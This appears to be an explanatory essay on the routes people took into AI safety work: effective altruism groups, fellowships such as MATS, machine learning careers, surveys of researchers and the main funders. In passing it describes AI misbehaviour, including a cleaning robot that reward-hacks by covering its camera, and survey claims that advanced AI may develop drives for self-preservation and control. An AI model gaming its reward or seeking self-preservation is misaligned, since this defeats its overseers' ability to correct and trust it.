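Asya's article includes career histories of people who came to AI safety through global health charity and people who did not. (Claude wrote the summaries, and Asya lightly edited them.) Aric, who presents videos for 80,000 Hours, found GiveWell as a teenager by searching for the most effective charities, and came round to AI safety at a workshop years later. Catherine found 80,000 Hours before university and then read MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, which relies heavily on examples from global health. Catherine became interested in AI through arguments with friends in Oxford's effective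 altruism group. Adam had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, and no charity appears in his history. Gabe is harder to classify, because he started with a book about human extinction by the founder of Giving What We Can.

The share of people who came through global health depends heavily on how career advice and student groups are labelled. In the 2023 survey, 82 people named a university group and 66 named 80,000 Hours. Some may have named both, so between 82 and 148 of the 329 respondents, or 25 to 45%, named at least one. Global health was one of the largest routes in the survey if all of these people count as coming through it, but a very small one if none do. Only 4% named Peter Singer's writing, the answer most closely connected with global poverty, and neither GiveWell nor Giving What We Can appears in the published list of common answers. The true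 figure lies somewhere in between, since some people who credited a group had probably joined it out of concern about poverty.

It seems best to reserve the global health label for people who encountered an argument about global health on their way into AI safety, such as Aric and Catherine. The student from 2024 came through effective altruism's career advice. Global health isn't part of her history, though it is part of 80,000 Hours' history and belongs in an account of how the institutions arose. The case for counting people like her under global health has also weakened since 2025, as 80,000 Hours has stopped producing new material on the subject.

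### Fellowships and courses

Many newcomers now go through the same few programmes before their first job, whatever first interested them in AI safety. They typically start with an introductory course, such as AI Safety Fundamentals, which BlueDot Impact has taught online to people all over the world, and then do a research fellowship. Fellows spend a few months on a project under an experienced researcher, which gives them a finished piece of work and a reference when they look for a job.

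MATS, the best known of these fellowships, was started by full-time students at Stanford. Its participants have come from very different backgrounds. Marius Hobbhahn was given Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and took degrees in machine learning to prepare for safety work. He paused his doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Ryan Kidd had read LessWrong at school and helped run an effective altruism group during a physics doctorate in Queensland. He took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course and the MATS pilot, sent the organisers a document suggesting improvements to the programme, and has helped to lead it since late 2022. Another participant, Adam, came from the Harvard group.

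*Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide to open problems for professional mathematicians, recommends MATS and the remote programme SPAR as places to find a mentor for a first project.

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

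With so many applicants, selectors strongly influence which routes appear to supply the field. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people apply to a fellowship, 200 from student groups and 800 from elsewhere, and it accepts 6% of the student group applicants and 1% of the others. Student groups would then supply a fifth of the applicants but 12 of the 20 fellows. The groups might have prepared their members well, or selectors might have preferred people who already knew the field's vocabulary.

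In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise beginners. This made employers reluctant to hire anyone who would need much help. They trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague they knew, more than degrees, interviews or publications. One complaint was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship lets an established researcher watch a newcomer work for months, though some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently. MATS runs fellowships itself, so it has an interest in concluding that they are useful.

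By MATS's own count, about 80% of those who took part before 2025 later worked on AI safety, and 10% founded organisations in the field. Shorter and less selective programmes probably do worse. As of spring 2026, all the research fellowships together were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, about twice the number of full-time posts McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Even if the field grew rapidly, they cannot all have found jobs in it. The total counts some people more than once, because doing several fellowships is common. Catherine did one at ERA in Cambridge and another at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, before going to Open Philanthropy.

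Applicants often hear of these programmes from someone they know. A member of the Oxford group told Catherine to apply to ERA, and Adam applied to MATS after talking to Buck Shlegeris at a retreat. 80,000 Hours also sends people to them. It counts places at MATS as placements from its job board, and credits the board with about 181 new placements in its latest survey of employers. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people from the board made up about a fifth of the top candidates. The board also lists jobs outside AI, so these figures are not limited to AI safety.

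Most fellows are early in their careers. AE Studio, a technology company, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. Most were under 30, and about three in five had been in the field for less than two years. People with long careers elsewhere can find it harder to enter the field, partly because some employers ask which of the community's programmes and events a candidate has attended.

People also enter AI safety work without a fellowship. The interviewees told MATS that leading AI companies separate safety research from the work of building safety measures into products. The companies fill the product jobs largely with their own engineers, who already know the systems. These engineers may have had no previous contact with fellowships, LessWrong or effective altruism.

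### Ahmed and colleagues on the culture of AI safety

The most detailed critical study of this kind of recruitment is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar of technology and society, and four colleagues at Princeton. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and takes a job building language models in order to reduce the risks from AI. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums.

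Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues examined four places where the community recruits members or produces ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that the team had started by looking at grants from the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived foundation of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Many recruits had studied computing, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy or physics. The recruits had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* and MacAskill's. Much of their research appeared on forums without peer review, and other researchers built on it very quickly because they thought the problem was urgent.

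Ahmed described people on the edge of the community in an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Some computer science professors used money from the FTX fund to free themselves from teaching, and saw it as an ordinary grant. Other people wore effective altruism merchandise and said they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. This fits Adam's account of the Harvard group, where friendships formed as he became more convinced that the problem was urgent.

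Ahmed and colleagues' description of how recruitment works is convincing, and much of it agrees with what the community's own funders say. Their claim that the whole field formed this way is weaker. The study looked at forums, career advice and an effective altruist's foundation, where effective altruists are likely to be found. Like Open Philanthropy's survey, it would have missed researchers outside those circles. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and left parallel ones, such as researchers on AI ethics, to other studies, so their work cannot show what share of safety researchers belong to that community. The study also began in 2022, before much of the field's recent growth.

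Another objection concerns how the study was reviewed. It appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper on transhumanism. The editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had collected papers about power that had been hard to publish, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Earlier reviewers had found many of the papers too negative or too ready to generalise about people. Metcalf thought those reviewers were discouraging criticism of their own community. He may be right, but reviewers who share an author's outlook are less likely to notice when a claim goes too far.

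AE Studio's research gives some reason to doubt that the communities have fully merged. As well as alignment researchers, AE Studio surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. They rated global health, animal welfare, and choosing between causes as the most promising areas. They gave AI risk an average of 3.84 on a five-point scale but expected other effective altruists to give it 4.43. Men outnumbered women by about two to one among the effective altruists and by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers.

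But these differences are hard to interpret, because AE Studio had asked alignment researchers not to take the effective altruism survey and so separated the two groups before comparing them. It also found nearly all its respondents through LessWrong and the EA Forum. The results show that many effective altruists are less concerned about AI than they think their movement is, but not how many alignment researchers are also effective altruists.

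*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and colleagues to warn that a close-knit field relying on trust and reputation may come to think too much alike. It proposes that researchers share their materials so that outsiders can check them. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller analysed networks of more than 6,000 papers and found that research on AI safety and research on AI ethics were largely separate. Their finding doesn't establish that safety researchers are cut off from machine learning.

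Transformer reported that some academics are suspicious of how the field recruits. A reader replied that most MATS fellows publish at the main machine learning conferences, and that MATS sponsors NeurIPS, the largest of them. If so, many people who entered the field through a fellowship now present their work alongside researchers who entered without one.

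## Careers in machine learning

Many people who came to AI safety through student groups or LessWrong had to learn machine learning, while others already knew it. A few senior researchers came to fear what their own field was building. Some researchers kept studying the same technical topics, which their colleagues began to call safety. Engineers also joined safety teams at AI companies and government institutes, sometimes with little earlier interest in safety.

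### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Long before he worked on AI safety, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked what would happen if AI research succeeded. The first edition of the standard AI textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig and published in 1995, ends with a short discussion of the question. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on keeping AI under human control, Russell recalled a 2013 talk at a London art gallery in which he listed candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future. They included an asteroid killing everyone and a visit from aliens, but he chose the arrival of superintelligent AI. He compared the lack of preparation for it to humanity sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had emailed to say they would land in 30 to 50 years.

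Russell's reason came from how his field designs systems. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective, which it gets better at achieving. If the objective is slightly wrong, a more capable machine does more damage. Russell gave the talk a year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, changed his mind later and much faster. In early May 2023, aged 75, he announced that he was leaving Google, and Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, he said he had always more or less ignored the threat to humanity's existence. Then he was shocked when PaLM, a Google language model, explained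 why a joke was funny.

He has also given a more technical reason. According to *Geoffrey Hinton*, an unofficial set of interview notes, he came to appreciate the advantage of digital language models while trying to design analog ones that would use much less power. Thousands of machines can run exact copies of a digital model, train them on different data, and then pool what the copies have learned. Hinton told a conference that people can pass on what they know about quantum mechanics only through a long and painful process, Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

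The difference in speed is enormous. Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (an invented example), contains 16 trillion bits, so reading it aloud would take

$$\frac{1.6 \times 10^{13}\ \text{bits}}{39\ \text{bits per second}} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds}$$

or roughly 13,000 years. Computers can copy it in minutes.

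In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that ChatGPT changed the public's mind, but that he changed his own when he understood this advantage. Neural networks had been so primitive 20 or 30 years earlier that worrying about them seemed silly. The joke and the analog research could both explain his change of mind, since the joke convinced him that the models were already good and the research convinced him that they would overtake people. But he emphasised different explanations in different interviews, and people often simplify their accounts of how they changed their minds.

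Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, gave the most detailed account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that he had read a preprint of *Human Compatible* and understood the argument intellectually, but it did not change his work. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably look quite different from existing systems, which made it hard to design safeguards. He was glad that other people studied safety, and he kept trying to make neural networks reason deliberately.

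When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected. GPT-4 reasoned better still, apparently without any fundamentally new design. He had spent two years on a method that might supply what these models still lacked, so he cut his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also expected human-level systems to lead automatically to superhuman ones, for a reason he thought Hinton had explained well in a talk in Cambridge the following May. He began reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also wrote that he often thought about his 20-month-old grandson.

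Russell's book was therefore Bengio's first serious contact with the problem, but he changed his mind more than three years later, because of progress in AI. None of the three men credits effective altruism, LessWrong or global health charity in these accounts. The effective altruism and LessWrong communities may still have influenced them indirectly. By 2019 Russell had been talking to people from both for years. Bengio thanked David Krueger, among others, for help with his essay, and McLean (2024) interviewed Krueger as an AI safety expert in *Big Picture AI Safety*.

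### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Most machine learning researchers do not change direction because of a book about the future. They look for problems on which they can run experiments. In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that described five such problems. It illustrates them with a cleaning robot:

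| Problem | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Rewarded for seeing no mess, it covers its camera |
| Scalable oversight | It cannot ask a person about every object it might throw away |
| Safe exploration | It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory |

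None of these problems requires a superhuman AI or a theory of charity. Researchers had studied some of them for years under other names, and a doctoral student could work on one without mentioning extinction.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, all working in machine learning or computer science, and at least three also had links to the communities around global health charity and LessWrong. Amodei, Olah and Mané worked at Google Brain, and Schulman worked at OpenAI after studying reinforcement learning at Berkeley. Steinhardt was taking a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford, and Christiano one in theoretical computer science at Berkeley. Christiano had written a paper on logic with Yudkowsky in 2013, and Steinhardt had posted on LessWrong. When Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI in March 2017, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers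 and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the best-known early attempt to interest machine learning researchers in safety, was partly the work of people who already knew the effective altruists and rationalists. A reader who took up reward hacking because of the paper might still have had no contact with either community. Several authors' later careers maintained the paper's connection to those communities. Anthropic, which co-author Dario Amodei co-founded, listed the paper in a job advertisement among its team's earlier work, next to GPT-3 and research on learning from human preferences.

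### Topics that gained or lost the safety label

Learning from human preferences shows how a safety topic can become ordinary engineering. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train a system to do things that are easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed people two short clips and asked which was better. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to give each clip a score $r$ that predicted the choices:

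$$P(\text{person prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The predicted chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if $A$ scores one point more. The robot then practised whatever raised its score, and about 900 comparisons were enough to teach it the backflip.

AI companies later used the method to make chatbots helpful. A keyword search for preprints on this and closely related methods found 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Many of the newer authors presumably wanted a better product and never thought of themselves as safety researchers. Someone who took up the method in 2017 out of concern about losing control of AI could have a very similar publication list to someone who took it up in 2024 to improve a shopping assistant.

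Robustness research, which studies whether a system still works when its inputs are unusual or an attacker has altered them, was long part of machine learning before people began to count it as AI safety. Whether a robustness paper counted could depend on where its authors worked. One reader of an early bibliography of safety papers noticed that it favoured AugMix, a robustness method with co-authors at DeepMind, over a related paper that had four times the citations but no DeepMind co-authors. The same reader thought the bibliography should include work from Zico Kolter's group on proving that small changes to an image cannot alter a network's answer. Researchers like these could work on a problem for years before other people considered them part of AI safety.

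*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of peer-reviewed safety papers, argues that such work is typical. It maps which terms appear together in the papers' titles and abstracts. The largest of four clusters concerns trust, accountability and assurance. Another centres on safe reinforcement learning, and a third on classifiers that withstand unusual or hostile data. The review concludes that AI safety is a natural extension of how engineers have always made technology reliable.

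The map is good evidence about topics but weaker evidence about the people who study them, because an author's vocabulary does not reveal why she chose the problem. *Concrete Problems*, for example, would look like reliability engineering on such a map. The review also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which excludes much of what the rationalist community writes. According to Transformer, that community built its own channels for sharing research, partly because peer review was too slow. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers.

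### Engineers on safety teams

Safety staff are also less likely than one might expect to have had a career in machine learning. According to Anthropic's recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the company's technical staff had no machine learning experience before they joined, and about half have doctorates. These figures cover all technical staff, most of whom do not work on safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear not to have published comparable figures.

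An earlier check of Anthropic's technical staff, by Jones, covered 24 people and found no doctorates in machine learning. Twelve had doctorates in other fields: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. In an undated hiring notice, Anthropic similarly wrote that most members of its interpretability team had come from other fields, including mathematics, neuroscience, data visualisation and software engineering.

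These backgrounds do not show how people became interested in AI safety. A physicist who joined a 24-person company with a declared safety mission may have spent years reading LessWrong first. Job requirements are slightly more informative. In an advertisement for alignment work that was online in late 2025, Anthropic asked for significant engineering experience but only "some familiarity" with technical safety research. An engineer could probably gain that familiarity from a few weeks of reading, without a fellowship or a student group.

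The eleven people in Nonlinear's interview study had more academic training, and all had studied a scientific or technical subject. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, from the same project, adds that three had dropped out of doctoral programmes. Most had done research as undergraduates, though often not on safety. General research experience seems to have mattered more than an early start in the field.

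The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, recruits from a wider range of professions. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff of roughly 100 that includes weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, with people from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, at least double the 50 full-time equivalents on McAleese's 2025 list. It has hired specialists in cybersecurity, biology and social science as well as machine learning, but gives no breakdown.

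Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, was lead author on a 2018 proposal, written with Christiano and Amodei, to have AI systems debate each other so that people could judge their answers. Chris Summerfield, a research director, is a neuroscientist who has worked at Oxford and Google DeepMind. At least one of the four worked closely with people from the communities before joining the government.

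A junior employee's job title can hide the same kind of history. The Star mentions a computer scientist named Davies, who went to Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Harvard has an active AI safety student group, so a Harvard degree followed by a government post is consistent with either route.

Safety teams remain small compared with the companies that employ them. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A company that moved a few dozen of its engineers to safety work could therefore noticeably change the mix of backgrounds in the field.

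### How far machine learning researchers share the worry

If mainstream researchers were already worried about catastrophe, AI safety could recruit from a very large pool without help from the communities. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a survey to test whether they were. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and some fellows of the safety programme ERA. About 10% (111 people) responded, though not all of them finished the survey. Two thirds of respondents were academics and about 9% were safety researchers.

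Of those who answered, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (rounded to 78% in the abstract). Safety researchers do not account for this result, because even if all of them agreed, about 75% of the other respondents must have agreed too. Nonresponse is a bigger problem, because people already interested in safety had more reason to reply to the email. If only half of those who did not reply would have agreed, the figure for everyone Field contacted would be about 53%.

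The statement is also weak enough for people with little concern about AI risk to agree with it. In the same survey, 43% thought catastrophic risks from advanced AI were generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. And 42% thought AI that does science better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field's results appeared in January 2025, and AI has advanced so much since then that respondents may now answer differently.

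Far fewer respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety:

| Term | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests reliably | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals tend to want the same means, such as staying switched on | 21% | 63% |
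| Coherent extrapolated volition | Building AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Field's abstract reports that only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which understates how many had. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name. Specialist terms are obscure in any field, and around two in five respondents were similarly unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning.

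Few knew the term instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Hinton made the same argument in the conference remarks that Brown reported, saying that an AI would quickly see control as a good subgoal because it helps with other goals. A vocabulary test is therefore a better measure of contact with the safety community than of agreement with its conclusions.

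Respondents tended to see AI either as a tool that people control or as an agent that might escape control. A similar division separated Karnofsky from Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. Respondents who saw AI as a tool knew fewer of the safety terms. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that one can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

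As part of the survey, Field randomly assigned respondents to read an extract by Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because it split only 87 people among four texts that each took under five minutes to read. But it does not support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument. Bengio had read Russell's whole book and did not change course until he saw what ChatGPT could do. Knowledge and worry were also only weakly linked in the survey. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated ($r = -0.23$). Even that link may exist because people who were already worried had read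 more.

In early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 researchers, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk from AI and asking what they thought. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that only 39% had heard of AI alignment. Some thought the problem was real, and others thought it would matter only in the distant future, if ever. When asked about working on it, some said they would or already had, while others felt unqualified or wanted to see more published research first.

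The percentages from Gates and Field are not directly comparable, because the samples differ and people can have heard of alignment without knowing it well. But two thirds of respondents in Field's survey knew at least a little about the alignment problem, which suggests that awareness grew considerably between the two studies.

Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by others in their field to philosophical arguments. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded Apollo Research, talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety and likewise found that the best place to start was with papers the academics' own community had accepted. *Concrete Problems* was a paper of this kind. Hobbhahn and the research group AI Impacts, in a 2022 survey, both found that less experienced researchers were more sympathetic to AI safety. Hinton and Bengio were therefore unusual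 in changing their minds after decades in the field.

AI safety researchers also disagree among themselves. McLean interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven more or less accepted the usual story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Several criticised their own field as too theoretical or too insular. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample probably leans away from the rationalists. A machine learning researcher who doubts the takeover story might still fit into AI safety.

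### Papers from inside and outside the communities

Publications can help find people whom surveys of the communities miss. Between 2019 and mid-2026, the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 55,794 papers. A language model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers, based on their titles and abstracts. The number rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026, excluding that year's NeurIPS. Between 2019 and 2026, the share of accepted papers classified as AI safety rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

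In a second check, authors' affiliations and acknowledgements were searched for safety organisations, fellowships and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. Papers without one increased from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the growth.

The connected group also includes papers from Google DeepMind and from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, so the effective altruist and rationalist networks' own share by affiliation could be lower than 16%. The check also missed roughly one affiliation in ten. More importantly, a professor with no listed connection may have read LessWrong at 17, while another may have accepted an Open Philanthropy grant only because it paid for a student. The papers are therefore strong evidence that most recent conference work on safety came from outside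 the specialist organisations, but only moderate evidence that the authors came from outside those networks.

The two groups also seem to publish on different topics, or at least in different places. Interpretability was the largest area at the conferences, with 657 papers, and adversarial robustness had 298. Only 9 papers were mainly about AI control (keeping an AI from doing harm even if it is working against its developers), and 5 were about deliberately building misbehaving models to study. Both topics are major interests of the specialist safety organisations, which often publish such work as preprints, reports or forum posts. Conference counts therefore understate the size of the communities, just as lists of safety organisations undercount academics.

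Under a looser definition of AI safety, the great majority of authors are outsiders. The Emerging Technology Observatory counted 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety between 2019 and 2024 with an author at an American organisation, or 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, compared with 585 safety papers at the three conferences over the same years. China had 6,772, and its annual output more than quadrupled. Most of these authors can have had little to do with communities whose surveys reach a few thousand people, but many of the articles would not count as AI safety under a definition focused on severe harm.

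Two social scientists chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that people in the field consider essential, using sources such as LessWrong's best posts and a Harvard syllabus. The papers have 1,815 authors, more than 95% of whom belong to one connected network of co-authors. People with more than one affiliation made up less than 10% of the authors but more than 60% of those who did most to connect the network. Most of them had moved between universities, companies and non-profits in mid-career. The selection favours work that the communities admire, and fellowships that use university mentors may make the universities' role look larger than it is. Even so, academic machine learning researchers and safety organisations clearly collaborate on these papers.

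A sample of prominent papers leaves out occasional contributors, and so do some larger studies. When Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics, they removed everyone with only one paper in the collection, which left 4,564 authors, about 22% of the total. The other 16,000 or so include students who never published again and established researchers who wrote one paper on safety or ethics before returning to their usual subject. It is debatable whether these established researchers belong to the field, but they would be far more likely to have come from ordinary academic careers than from fellowships.

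### From philosophy to experiments

AI safety has moved towards work that uses the skills of machine learning researchers. A genealogy of the field compiled in 2026 contains 323 dated events, such as the founding of organisations, major papers and grants. The share of events classed as foundations and strategy, which covers philosophical work on the far future, forecasting and mathematical theories of ideal agents, fell from 67% in 2005 to 2013 to 6% in 2024 to mid-2026. Technical safety work rose to about 60%.

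The first percentage is based on only nine events, six of which were about foundations and strategy. Classifying two of those six differently would lower it to 44%. The later period has more than 80 events, and 6% of those is about five, so the philosophical work did not shrink much in absolute terms while almost everything else grew. The compilers also searched recent years much more thoroughly, and a list of events measures what they recorded rather than how many people did the work.

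The direction of the change is still believable because other evidence is consistent with it. MIRI, which once looked for logicians, turned from technical research to policy and communication in 2024, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed that April. Governments and companies each account for about a quarter of the events since 2024, whereas the earliest events include no governments and hardly any companies. These employers mostly need people who can run experiments on large models, find security holes or write reliable software. Machine learning graduates and engineers already have those skills, but so do the many LessWrong readers who became programmers, so the shift in topics alone is not enough to tell which group researchers came from.

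## Who paid for AI safety work

Most private funding for AI safety work since 2015 has come from a few fortunes, nearly all made in software, the internet or cryptocurrency. Much of it reached researchers through Open Philanthropy, which began inside GiveWell.

The same donation can involve both technology wealth and global health charity. Technology is the business in which the donor earned the money, and global health charity is one set of organisations and advisers that can carry it to the recipient. Money made from Facebook can reach AI safety through a charity evaluator, while money made from Skype can get there without one. Neither the source of the money nor its route explains why a donor chose AI safety, which depends on the donor's own history.

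### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook in 2004 and left four years later to start Asana, which makes office software. In 2010 he and Tuna, then a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Moskovitz wrote in their letter that he saw the Facebook money more as a tool for benefiting the world than as personal wealth.

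Tuna left journalism to work out how to use the money. She read Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, the book that had led Ajeya Cotra to GiveWell, and met Holden Karnofsky. In 2011 she joined GiveWell's board, and she and Moskovitz started a foundation, Good Ventures, which gave to GiveWell's recommended charities. Open Philanthropy grew out of the partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, so the couple had worked with GiveWell for about four years by then.

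The order of events doesn't show that global health work led them to AI. Karnofsky, who advised them, said he changed his own mind because of the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and progress in machine learning. Alexander Berger, who wrote the 2025 letter and spent most of his time at the organisation on global health, recalled that he at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought.

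Coefficient Giving's spending on AI was modest for years and then grew very fast. Its funding for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives larger totals for the same years, $168 million and $351 million, because it also counts security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training programmes such as MATS.

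By the autumn of 2026, AI giving was on track to pass $1 billion for the year, though Berger had warned in March that it might not rise dramatically. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, and it was making larger grants more quickly than before. Its biggest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute.

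Moskovitz and Tuna remain by far the largest source of Coefficient Giving's funding, but other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025. In the post *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff expected to direct around $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI in 2026, plus more from dozens of other funders.

### Jaan Tallinn

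Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, was one of the founding engineers of Skype, which eBay bought in 2005. He told the journalist Mara Hvistendahl that in 2009 he came across an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, kept reading, and arranged to meet him. He then began giving money to Yudkowsky's institute.

GiveWell had no part in this. In 2011 Tallinn and Karnofsky argued at length about whether the institute deserved support, with Tallinn in favour and Karnofsky against, and GiveWell published the exchange. Tallinn later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and, with Victoria Krakovna and others, the Future of Life Institute. His money therefore came from technology and reached AI safety work through the rationalist community.

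Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019 with about $2 million that he had donated to another charity. Assessors estimate how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, and software uses their estimates to propose how to divide the money. Andrew Critch, who helped design this process, had worked at MIRI and co-founded CFAR. Longterm Wiki, which compiles figures from elsewhere, puts Tallinn's lifetime giving at more than $150 million, about 86% of it for AI safety, but these figures are at best a rough guide.

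The fund's main round in 2026 came to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its estimated range, mostly because Moskovitz joined in. The published grants add up to about $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz. The largest amount from Moskovitz, $3 million, went to Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong. His money had previously reached AI safety through GiveWell's offshoot, and now some of it also came through a process built by rationalists. Some grants were for work outside AI, including one of Moskovitz's larger ones, $1.2 million for research on ageing.

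### Musk, Buterin and Bankman-Fried

Elon Musk, who made his money from PayPal, Tesla and SpaceX, recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015, soon after the Future of Life Institute held the conference on AI risk that settled Karnofsky's doubts, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research.

Nearly 300 teams applied, and that summer the institute shared about $7 million among 37 of them. Many were university computer scientists, including Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy, an offshoot of GiveWell, added about $1.2 million to the competition in one of its first AI grants. Most of the money came from wealth made at Tesla and PayPal, and the institute that distributed it had rationalist founders.

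Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a far larger gift. In 2021 the promoters of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him a huge number of tokens he had not asked for. He gave most of them away, and the Future of Life Institute valued its share at about $665 million. That figure overstates what the institute could spend, because selling so many tokens pushes down their price.

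It is hard to tell how Buterin came to fund AI safety. He often cites Scott Alexander and other rationalist writers, which suggests he came to it through such writing, as Tallinn did. But he gave GiveWell roughly $50 million in Ether and MIRI about $4 million in the same month, and the timing doesn't show that either cause led him to the other.

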